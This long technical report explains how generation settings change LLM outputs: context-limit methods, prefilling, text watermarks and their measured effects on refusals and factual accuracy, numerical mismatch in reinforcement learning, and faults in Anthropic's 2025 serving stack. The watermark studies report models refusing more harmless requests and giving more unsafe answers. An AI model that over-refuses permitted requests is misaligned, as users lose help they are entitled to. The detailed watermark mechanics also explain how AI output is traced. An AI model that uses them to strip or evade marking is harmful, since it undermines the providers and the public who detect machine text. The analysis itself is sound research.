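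Two methods make the limits less rigid. Elastic Reasoning, which Nie and colleagues discuss, sets separate limits for the trace and the answer during reinforcement learning, so that a long trace cannot crowd out the answer. Delethink, a method from Aghajohari and colleagues, instead pauses generation after 8,000 tokens and deletes everything except the problem, the first hundred tokens of the trace and the most recent 4,000 or so. The model then continues from what remains, and the cycle repeats. A model trained this way with a total of 24,000 tokens kept improving when allowed 128,000.

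Delethink even helped the version trained with an ordinary 24,000-token limit, raising its accuracy on AIME 2025 by nearly four points without further training. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that the short prefix made the model behave as though it still had plenty of space. If they are right, the model had learned to respond to the amount of text in its context, which a program can change without any message to the model.

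### Prefilled openings

The dummy trace that Ma and colleagues used is an example of prefilling, in which the program writes the first tokens of a response and the model writes the rest. A developer who wants JSON can prefill the opening brace. This avoids a problem with masks, which may let a model produce line breaks indefinitely instead of the brace.

Prefilling also doesn't change the relative odds of the possible continuations. Suppose a model starts one response in 10,000 with a brace. Rejection sampling would need 10,000 attempts on average to get such a response. Prefilling the brace produces exactly the same distribution in one attempt, because both methods sample the remaining tokens from the model's probabilities given the same opening. A single fixed opening with no rule about what follows therefore cannot cause the distortion that masks do.

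But if a model rarely starts a response with a brace, those probabilities may be unreliable, as with any unusual prefix. Prefilling works best when the opening resembles those used in training and ends at a natural token boundary. If it ends elsewhere, it needs a repair such as token healing.

A language model has no separate record of which tokens were sampled from its output. The network receives the same input whether the sampler drew a word or a program inserted it, so it computes the same next-token distribution in both cases. It can still detect that a word fits badly, because its computations at the previous position favoured other words. If a user asks whether the model meant to write an odd word, this poor fit could lead it to answer no. Poor fit is an imperfect sign of insertion, because an inserted word may be one the model would probably have produced anyway, and sampling at a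 high temperature can also produce improbable words.

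## Watermarks added while text is generated

A watermark is a pattern in the choice of tokens. Unlike a phrase that a program inserts into a response, it cannot be noticed by readers, but a provider can detect it with a secret key. Like temperature, it acts on every response. Researchers have found almost no effect on ordinary prose, but some tests of refusals and exact facts show changes, whose direction varies between models.

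### Why providers mark text

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, list election manipulation by bots and cheating on coursework among the misuses that detecting machine-written text could limit. Developers also want to keep such text out of training data. A provider could store every response and search the archive, but this raises privacy problems. It could also train a classifier. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that such classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar material and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often.

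Providers now also have a legal reason to watermark text. Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has required them to mark generated content in a machine-readable way. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, and that Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a watermark based on Google's method.

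### Raising the scores of a secret list

In the design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The program then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before applying the softmax. If the green tokens had a total probability of g, their new share is

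g·e^δ / (g·e^δ + 1 − g)

With g at 0.5 and δ at 2, the share rises to about 88%. The split changes at every step because the previous token changes.

A detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count green tokens without running the model. In a test with OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The detector flagged passages with more than about 128 green tokens, which should happen with unmarked text only three times in 100,000. It caught 98.4% of the watermarked passages. The average green share was 80% rather than 88% because the model often strongly favours one token, and the bonus then has less effect.

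A stricter version forbids red tokens altogether, which amounts to a random mask and might rule out "Obama" after "Barack". Adding a bonus affects near-certain tokens much less. For example, a red token with a probability of 0.999 keeps a probability of at least 0.993.

Watermarking may also make a refusal less likely. Suppose again that a response can open with a refusing token, at 0.98, or an answering token, at 0.02. If only the answering token is green, the refusing token falls to 0.87, about the same as at a temperature of 2. If only the refusing token is green, it rises to 0.997, and if both or neither are green, it stays at 0.98. Averaged over these four equally likely cases, its probability is 0.957, so the chance of an answering opening more than doubles. Random lists therefore make a very likely token less likely on average, even though they favour no particular token.

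### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, the method from Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind, leaves the model's scores alone and changes how the program draws a token. With three layers, it works as follows:

1. The program draws eight candidates from the next-token distribution, after any temperature or truncation. The same token can appear several times.
2. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, separately for each layer.
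3. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher score for that layer advances, and a random choice settles ties.
4. The four winners meet in the second layer and the last two in the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. This average should be about 0.5 without a watermark and higher with one. The researchers generally used 30 layers. A vectorised calculation avoids the need to draw a billion candidates, which would be impractical.

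Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and a score of 1, while token B has a probability of 0.4 and a score of 0. A loses a single match only when both candidates are B, so it wins with a probability of 1 − 0.4², or 0.84.

| Scores set by the key | A wins, two candidates | A wins, three candidates |
|---|---|---|
| A higher | 0.840 | 0.936 |
| B higher | 0.360 | 0.216 |
| Equal | 0.600 | 0.600 |
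| Average over keys | 0.600 | 0.588 |

Two tokens can tie by both scoring 0 or both scoring 1, so ties count twice in the average. With two candidates per match, the average exactly equals the model's probability. Three candidates give a stronger watermark but move the average away from that probability.

The watermark is weak when the model has little choice, as in code or short factual answers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that six older Claude models may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes the temperature, top-p or top-k from the default.

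### Averages over keys and single keys

A watermark preserves the distribution if its outputs, averaged over all possible keys, have the same probabilities as plain sampling. If the provider chose a new key for every response, users would get outputs with exactly those probabilities. But a detector needs the key, so a provider has reason to keep using the same one.

The Gumbel watermark, another distribution-preserving design, shows how much this matters. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number between 0 and 1, r(v), for each token v, and the program picks the token with the highest value of

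log p(v) − log(−log r(v))

Averaged over random keys, this method selects each token with exactly its original probability p(v). With a fixed key, the same prompt always produces the same response. In the example with two openings, ten attempts with plain sampling have about an 18% chance of producing at least one opening that answers. With a fixed Gumbel key, all ten attempts open the same way, with a refusal for 98% of keys and an answer for the other 2%.

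A fixed key can also affect different prompts in the same direction. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker, so a watermark that depends on only the last few tokens treats the first token of every response the same way. If the only two possible first tokens are one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, the Gumbel rule reduces to a fixed threshold on the probability of the refusing token. With a key that sets the threshold at 0.3, the model refuses every request whose refusal probability is above 0.3, including many harmless ones. With a key that sets it at 0.99, the model begins to answer a request whose refusal probability is 0.98. Averaged over keys, each request is refused at the rate the model assigns to it, but users are only exposed to the key in use.

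SynthID-Text is milder because some randomness remains, but it too makes repeated responses to a prompt more alike. Within a response, the same scores would apply whenever the same four tokens recur, and this repeated bias can cause loops, so the program switches the watermark off for those steps. Dathathri and colleagues prove that, with this safeguard, the probability of any single whole response is unchanged when averaged over keys. They chose this level of protection for most of their experiments because protecting several responses jointly makes the watermark harder to detect.

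### Twenty million Gemini responses

Before adopting SynthID-Text, Google tested it on live traffic by sending a random fraction of queries to a watermarked version of Gemini and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one. The test covered about 20 million responses, which users could rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

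Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare pairs of Gemma 7B responses to 3,000 questions asking for explanations. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

Nemecek and colleagues later tested the open-source version independently on two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters. On prose, the watermark's effect was no larger than that of changing the random seed, which also makes ordinary samples differ. On code, one model lost three percentage points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss. Detection of the watermark in code was close to chance.

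### Refusals and truthfulness

Neither of those studies focused on safety. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested the green-list and Gumbel watermarks, but not SynthID-Text, on 3,819 harmful requests and 680 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process". They sampled at a temperature of 1.

They found that watermarking affected models differently. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave more unsafe responses, with little change in how often they refused harmless requests. Qwen2 7B refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% with green lists and 9.1% with Gumbel) and gave more unsafe responses (up 1.2% and 3.9%). Phi-3-Mini became more cautious, giving fewer unsafe responses but refusing more harmless requests (up 14.2% with green lists and 43.5% with Gumbel). It is unclear whether these percentages are relative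 changes or percentage points. Without a watermark, Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 harmless requests, so 43.5% could mean about 44 more refusals if the change is relative, or nearly 300 if it is in percentage points.

Larger models were also affected. Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe responses under either watermark, while green-list watermarking made Qwen2.5-14B overcautious.

Verma and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 5. All four smaller models scored lower with a watermark, and green lists lowered scores more than Gumbel did. Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B scored substantially lower, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B hardly changed.

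The researchers suggest that words important for refusing may happen to be on the green list for one model and the red list for another. This cannot fully explain the Gumbel results, because that watermark has no lists and preserves each next-token distribution on average. A fixed key that treats the start of every response alike, or scores that repeat within a response, could produce large shifts in either direction. Running the same requests under many keys would help show whether the shifts are caused by the method or by a particular key.

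### Why user ratings can miss the change

The Gemini result and the alignment tests may both be right, since they involved different watermarks and models and measured different things. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a watermark raises the share of harmful requests that a model answers from 2% to 6%. Only 0.004% of all responses would change, which is less than the differences that Google could not distinguish from chance. User ratings may also miss the change, because a user who gets help with a harmful request may click thumbs-up.

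Overall ratings can hide other changes too. A model might refuse more harmless requests and fewer borderline ones, leaving its overall rating unchanged, and a user who asks when something happened often cannot tell that the answer is wrong. Alignment tests concentrate on requests where a small shift matters, so they are more likely to detect one, but they don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter it.

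In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how watermarks affect factual accuracy. They put the necessary facts in the prompt and counted the answers that the watermark made wrong, minus those it made right. Accuracy fell with all six methods they tried, including green lists, Gumbel and a version of SynthID. With green lists, accuracy fell most for numbers and dates.

They attribute the errors partly to the watermark's effect on the factual token and partly to the changed prefix. In their illustration, the watermark first turns "meeting" into "session", which is harmless, but the model then writes "May 21" instead of "May 12". To isolate the second effect, they switched the watermark off whenever the next token was a fact. The model's attention weights on the relevant words in the prompt still fell as the watermark in the preceding text became easier to detect.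 But lower attention is only indirect evidence of more errors. For the distribution-preserving methods, a consistent loss of accuracy again raises the question of how much of the loss depends on the key.

### Preserving behaviour

Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four watermarked responses and returning the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human preferences. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the better of two responses scores on average 0.56σ above the mean, so two responses are enough to offset a watermark that lowers the mean score by less than that. In their tests, choosing from two to four responses largely restored truthfulness and safety to the unwatermarked level or raised them above it, and the watermark's detectability hardly changed. Choosing the response with the lowest perplexity did not work, because a fluent response can still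 be unsafe.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, since choosing the best of four responses would also improve an unwatermarked model. Choosing among responses compensates for the damage without removing its cause, and it multiplies the amount of text to generate. It also requires several different responses, which a fixed Gumbel key cannot produce, so the researchers added a second random draw. With that draw, the method no longer preserves the distribution even on average. The probability of a token falls from 0.9 to about 0.82, and by the same formula that of a refusal token falls from 0.98 to 0.94.

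Another approach leaves out the watermark where a small change could do the most harm. Ye and colleagues exempt tokens that belong to facts in the prompt and increase the network's attention to those facts. Together, the two changes cut the loss of accuracy by about 90%, with the watermark still strong enough for the detector to catch 90% of watermarked text at a 1% false alarm rate. However, a wrong date that does not appear in the prompt can still receive a bonus, while the correct date cannot because it is exempt.

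The same idea could protect refusals. A provider could start the watermark after the first few tokens, which would make the watermark in a long response only slightly harder to detect. SynthID-Text's safeguard against repetition could do part of this automatically if it also checked against earlier responses. If it checked against the last 100, it would watermark the first token after a standard prompt ending in only one of every 100 responses.

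Providers could also vary the watermark by type of request. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) proposes written rules for this, such as leaving low-risk editing unmarked and putting robustness ahead of quality for requests prone to misuse. To find settings that satisfy each rule, a provider must generate, attack and score watermarked text, but it can do this before deployment.

Outsiders cannot yet check whether deployed watermarks leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) claims no practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs, but the company has not released matched outputs with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call for such a release, for disclosure of the settings, and for independent audits. Testing refusals would require matched outputs for many borderline requests, with the watermarked ones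 generated using the keys in use.

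## Reinforcement learning when sampling and training compute different probabilities

Reinforcement learning has an unintended mismatch that acts during training, unlike watermarks, which providers add deliberately afterwards. One program samples the rollouts, while another computes their probabilities and updates the weights, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to each token. Since the updates depend on these probabilities, the mismatch can change the model itself. In several experiments, it caused a model that had been improving to lose most of what it had learned.

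### Two programs with the same weights

At the start of a training step, the trainer copies its weights to an inference engine such as vLLM, which samples rollouts for many prompts in parallel, one token at a time. The trainer later processes each finished rollout in a single pass. The two programs use different low-level routines, called kernels.

The kernels disagree because computers round the results of arithmetic. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds anything in between. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.003 a second time gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078. Different kernels add numbers in different orders, and a single kernel may change its order depending on the number of prompts in the batch.

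Programs can also round at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) explains that a kernel that performs two consecutive operations can keep the intermediate result in a 32-bit format. Two separate kernels usually store that result in BF16, which adds a rounding step.

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding error can change which of two closely scored sub-networks the model uses, which changes the input to every later layer. Yu and colleagues found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding accounted for the many small mismatches between the engine's and trainer's probabilities, and that routing differences greatly enlarged the rare extreme ones.

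Disagreements also occur in models without such sub-networks. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*. Under greedy decoding, the engine generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At the position where the engine chose "that", the trainer assigned about 56% probability to a colon and a line break, so greedy decoding with the trainer's probabilities would have produced a different sentence.

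### The importance ratio

The importance ratio of a token is the trainer's probability for it divided by the engine's. If the trainer's probability is 0.51 and the engine's is 0.50, the ratio is 1.02. The ratio of a whole rollout is the product of its token ratios. Importance sampling weights each rollout by its ratio, which on average gives the same update as sampling from the trainer's own probabilities.

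Small differences per token can multiply into an enormous ratio over a rollout. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio is 0.001 for every token, so the two probabilities differ by only 0.1%. Over 10,000 tokens the logarithms add up to 10, and the rollout's ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the signs of the logarithms were random, the sum would typically be about 0.1 in size, and the ratio would be between about 0.9 and 1.1.

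In practice, the errors are biased, because the engine samples a token more often when it overestimates the token's probability. Sampled tokens therefore tend to have ratios below 1. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) reports this bias for improbable tokens and proposes excluding them from the training objective. The average log-ratio over all sampled tokens is minus the KL divergence from engine to trainer, so it is never positive. Ke and colleagues measured divergences between 0.0004 and 0.0007 per token in three models. At 0.0007, the log-ratios of a 10,000-token rollout would add up to −7 on average, or a ratio of about 0.001 for the whole rollout.

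The rollouts' ratios must average 1 over everything the engine could sample, so if most are far below 1, a few must be very large. Those few dominate any update that uses the exact ratios, which makes exact correction right on average but very noisy.

### Collapse with and without the numerical gap

A sudden loss of reward during training, called collapse, can have many causes, including badly chosen settings and faulty rewards. To isolate the numerical gap, Zhong and colleagues built an engine called VeXact. It uses the trainer's model code and kernels and adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Its probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit.

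Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained on mathematics with each engine. With vLLM, the reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255 on training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on AIME 2024. With VeXact, it kept rising and reached 0.753 on training problems and 0.534 on AIME 2024. Since only the engine differed, this is strong evidence that the numerical gap alone can cause a collapse.

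The result also held for a smaller model and a more common training method, which makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. The method limits how far an update can move a token's probability from its old value, which developers can take from either the sampling program or the trainer. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and the trainer's old values, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's own values, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero.

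Using the engine's probabilities accounts for how the rollouts were sampled, but the trainer still computes the direction of each update from its own probabilities. Zhong and colleagues tracked how token probabilities changed over the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K. For 17.3% of tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the advantage, falling when it should have risen or the reverse. With VeXact, every change matched the sign of the advantage.

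### Capping the ratio

The most common correction is truncated importance sampling, which limits each ratio to a maximum C. If C is 2, a token with a ratio of 50 gets a weight of 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting a small bias in return for bounded variance.

Reports differ on how well this correction works. Zhong and colleagues combined a cap on each token's ratio with a rule that discards any rollout whose total mismatch is too large, and training then closely followed the VeXact run. But they had the VeXact run as a reference, and they warn that developers without one have to choose the thresholds largely by trial and error. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several variants on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose training collapsed around step 300 without correction. Capping each token's ratio prevented the collapse.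 Most of the other variants only delayed it, and those runs ended up worse than the uncorrected one.

Yu and colleagues object that a fixed cap is the same for very different disagreements. A ratio of 2 can mean that the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the engine gave it 0.495, which is a serious disagreement, or that the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.005, which matters much less. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the trainer's probability and λ is a constant. With λ at 1, the cap is 1.99 for a token at 0.01 and 1.01 for one at 0.99. In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score over five mathematics benchmarks of the corrections they tried.

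### More precise arithmetic

Other researchers reduce the gap instead of correcting for it. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, recommend replacing BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16 uses more of its bits for precision, so the next number after 1 is about 1.001 and rounding errors are eight times smaller than in BF16. But it covers a much narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Developers avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number.

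Qi and colleagues report that using FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms, models and software frameworks. However, Zhang and colleagues report that changing the number format did not prevent collapse in their experiment, so whether it helps may depend on the setup.

Ke and colleagues found that a much smaller change could be enough. They ran the engine and the trainer each in compiled or eager mode, which round at different points. Training was stable when both used the same mode and collapsed when they used different ones. They then left the engine unchanged and made the trainer keep 32-bit intermediate results in three parts of the network, to match the engine's rounding.

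Matching only the calculation that encodes token positions between sampling and training prevented collapse in all four models trained, all from the Qwen family. In the three models where the effect on the divergence was measured, this change removed only 22.1%, 3.4% and 8.9% of it. The size of the divergence is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse. Some rounding errors may push the weights in a consistent direction while others cancel out, though the experiment does not establish this.

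### Fixed and moving mismatch

Zhang and colleagues found that the mismatch grew as training went on in their runs, and that cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth kept the mismatch low. If the mismatch were just a fixed rounding error, the learning rate should not affect it. They suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the network magnifies rounding errors.

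Since a low learning rate makes early training slow, they lower it only after a surge in average response length, which they treat as a warning sign. Length roughly tripled around step 100, long before the collapse. They then halve the learning rate at intervals of about 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, down to a tenth of the starting value. This schedule stabilised both models they tested and raised the models' best validation accuracy. The evidence that the gap itself grows is weaker. Their measure, as they define it, sums log probabilities over a whole response, so longer responses would raise it even if the gap per token stayed the same.

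Li and colleagues separate the numerical gap, which exists even when the engine and trainer use the same weights, from policy lag. The lag arises because, to save time, the engine may keep sampling with old weights while the trainer updates its own. Suppose the engine gave a token a probability of 0.40, the trainer would have given it 0.41 with the same old weights, and the trainer now gives it 0.50. The numerical gap is log(0.41/0.40), or 0.025, and the lag is log(0.50/0.41), or 0.198. They add up to the full log-ratio, log(0.50/0.40), or 0.223.

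In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps. In one set of runs, the sampling engine used an 8-bit format, and the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout. In another set, the engine kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, and the gap due to outdated weights grew a hundredfold.

They also tested score centering, a correction that Marek and Ryabinin (2026) introduced in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. If every possible next token had the same advantage, the updates at that position should average to zero. When the engine samples tokens at different rates from the trainer's probabilities, the average is not zero, and score centering subtracts it. The table gives final accuracy on test puzzles.

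| Correction | Engine in 8-bit format | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance ratio | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model scored 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date 16-bit engine. Score centering fully repaired the damage from the 8-bit format but repaired much less of the damage from old weights. Li and colleagues explain that a biased update moves the trainer's weights further from the engine's, which increases the lag and biases the next update. Their own method therefore also copies the trainer's weights to the engine whenever the ratios become too uneven. With this rule and old weights at the start, Qwen3-1.7B reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for an up-to-date engine.

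Their claim that the numerical gap is fixed is based on short runs with small models. *AIS* (2026) describes the mismatch from 8-bit rollouts as changing during training, and Ke and colleagues saw the divergence rise as their uncorrected runs collapsed. The gap may stay steady in a stable run and widen once the weights deteriorate, in which case a rising mismatch is partly a symptom of collapse. A lower learning rate could help either way, because it also limits the harm from each biased update.

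### Top-p sampling during training

Truncated sampling creates a mismatch even if both programs compute the same scores. Suppose again that tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the engine samples with a top-p of 0.8. The rollouts contain A two thirds of the time, B one third of the time and C never, but the trainer still computes a probability of 0.1 for C.

If every rollout has the same advantage, the average update changes each token's score in proportion to the advantage multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities (the engine's minus the trainer's). For an advantage of +1, these differences give +0.067 for A, +0.033 for B and −0.1 for C. The update lowers C's probability even though no rollout sampled C. An advantage of −1 reverses the signs and raises C's probability, again without any evidence about C.

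Wang and colleagues, who also surveyed the samplers that developers use, proved a general version of this result. When sampling uses top-k, top-p or a temperature below 1, a positive average advantage makes the next-token distribution more concentrated, and a negative one makes it flatter.

Importance ratios cannot correct this. In the example, the ratio is 0.9 for both A (0.6/0.667) and B (0.3/0.333), so multiplying by it shrinks the unwanted push by a tenth without changing its direction. C is never sampled, so there is nothing to reweight. In experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, where truncation removed about 1% of the probability on average, 98% of the effect remained after applying importance ratios.

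In group-based training, the average advantage per token can be negative even though the advantages in each group add up to zero, because longer responses contribute more tokens. If a correct response has 500 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 2,000 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.3. Wrong responses tend to be longer, especially when developers count unfinished ones as failures, so the distribution gets flatter. Truncation can then remove more probability at each step, which strengthens the next push toward a flatter distribution.

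The 2B model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, counting unfinished responses as failures, fell to 28.1% at step 25 and zero at step 50. Adjusting the advantages to average zero per token only delayed the collapse, because wrong responses also pass through prefixes where the model is less certain and truncation removes more. When the trainer instead applied the engine's truncation to its own probabilities, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps.

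### DeepSeek-V3.2's sampling masks

DeepSeek applies this last remedy by storing the lists of removed tokens, and calls the method Keep Sampling Mask. In the example, the trainer then gives A, B and C the same probabilities as the engine did, 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which removes the unwanted push. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar method for mixture-of-experts models, Keep Routing, in which the trainer reuses the engine's choice of sub-networks. DeepSeek calls Keep Routing crucial for stable training. *Stale but Stable* reports that another model, MAI-Thinking-1, uses sampling masks in the same way, but its own approach is simply to switch truncation off.

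DeepSeek's report also states that combining top-p sampling with the masks "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training", but it gives no figures or comparison run to support this. DeepSeek rewarded the model for language consistency on reasoning and agent tasks, which could have produced the same result.

The claim is plausible because top-p keeps very improbable foreign words out of the rollouts, so training cannot reinforce them when an answer happens to be correct. But top-p would then be responsible for the effect, and the masks would only keep training stable. Comparing runs with and without the masks, all with the same language reward, would show what the masks add.

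The masks also make the model more dependent on the truncation used in sampling. When the trainer masks a token, the update at that step does not directly change the token's score. If a company later serves the model without truncation, it may produce tokens whose probabilities this stage of training did little to correct.

### From unstable training to the finished model

Most of these experiments measure whether training collapses. A collapsed model is unlikely to reach users, because developers can see the reward fall and go back to an earlier version. Collapse is also easy to recognise from the model's answers. In Li and colleagues' runs with old engine weights, two collapsed models gave answers of about 26 tokens, and another kept writing up to the length limit.

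A smaller loss of accuracy is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues continued training a 9B reasoning model for ten steps with truncated rollouts. Its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3% without a correction and rose to 84.2% when the trainer applied the same truncation. They tested both versions with the truncated sampler, so the results reflect how each would perform when served with those settings. Part of the gain may be recovery from the 20 steps of uncorrected training that the starting model had already gone through. The usual warning signs may not reveal the problem either. In one of the vLLM runs by Zhong and colleagues, standard estimates of divergence stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

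Qi and colleagues also raise a concern they call the deployment gap. The trainer improves the model under its own probabilities, but users receive text from the inference engine, and the weights that work best in one may not work best in the other. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) likewise argues that developers should optimise for the engine that serves users. Importance ratios cannot close this gap because they correct the update towards the trainer's distribution.

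Ordinary rounding differences seem to matter little once a model has finished training. Qi and colleagues ran the 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs in three formats, sampling 32 responses per problem, each up to 32,000 tokens long. It scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format, and greater precision gave no consistent advantage. Larger precision faults in a deployed service can still do harm, as one at Anthropic did. Rounding does more damage in training because each biased update changes the weights that produce the next batch of rollouts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and arithmetic puzzles, so it is unclear whether an unnoticed mismatch in training also changes how often a model refuses or how truthful it is.

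## Three changes to generation in Anthropic's products

Small numerical errors can harm a finished model's output if they affect which tokens the sampler considers. In 2025, a precision problem at Anthropic, and then the attempted fix, caused some Claude models to drop their most probable next token. Two later changes affected how Anthropic's models generated text. In March and April 2026, the company altered its programming tool, Claude Code, to save time and tokens. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that weakened some answers.

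The 2025 faults were unintentional. The Claude Code changes were product choices that risked some quality for speed or brevity, and one of them also contained a fault. The Fable 5 safeguard was designed to make answers worse.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in time. Two affected the choice of tokens, and the other sent requests to the wrong servers. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic's small, medium and large models.)

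| Fault | Start | Models | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token missing | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |
| Wrong characters in answers | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4, complete by September 18 |

Both sampling faults occurred on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia and Amazon chips and aims for the same quality on all three.

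### How the most probable token disappeared

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero, although greedy decoding should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

The program was comparing probabilities at two levels of precision. Claude's next-token probabilities are in BF16, the 16-bit format whose coarse rounding can destabilise reinforcement learning. The TPU's processor works in a 32-bit format, so the compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, could run some operations at 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then identify different tokens as the most probable.

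A simplified example shows how a token can vanish this way. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. In this range, BF16 can store only multiples of about 0.002, so it rounds both to 0.4004, and they tie at 16 bits but not at 32. If the program computes the highest probability at 32 bits, 0.4012, and then keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high, it discards the most probable token, because 0.4004 is below 0.4012.

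On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code to fix the precision problem. The new code also improved the handling of tokens near the cut-off for top-p sampling, which discards the least probable tokens. The engineers removed the December workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary, but it had been hiding another error.

To apply top-p, the program first has to rank the most probable tokens. A large model runs across tens of chips, so ranking involves moving data between them. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable ones, where they should hardly matter. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), a compiler bug sometimes made the operation return completely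 wrong results, which could omit the most probable token.

Losing the top token has the same effect as masking it, so the damage is worst where the model is most certain. If "Obama" had a probability of 0.999 after "Barack", the program would have to choose among tokens with a combined probability of 0.001, and its choice would become part of the prefix. A refusal could lose its usual opening in the same way, although Anthropic published no figures on refusals.

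The error was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the error on Haiku 3.5, and users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with the same error. The engineers also withdrew the new code from Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though they never reproduced the error there.

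Anthropic then switched to exact top-k and ran more of the calculation at 32 bits, which was slightly less efficient. The fix could also change outputs a little, because some tokens near the top-p threshold might now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic said a few users might benefit from adjusting their top-p setting.

### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

The second sampling fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Top-p sampling does little to filter out such tokens, because it keeps those with a high probability.

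Reasoning models also mix languages after reinforcement learning, but in that case training has changed the weights to make the foreign word more probable. With the TPU fault, Claude's weights were unchanged and the servers produced the wrong probabilities. A stray foreign word is therefore not enough to show that something went wrong in training.

### Requests on the wrong servers

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in up to a million tokens of text at once. The error involved no change to the sampler. Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

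At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

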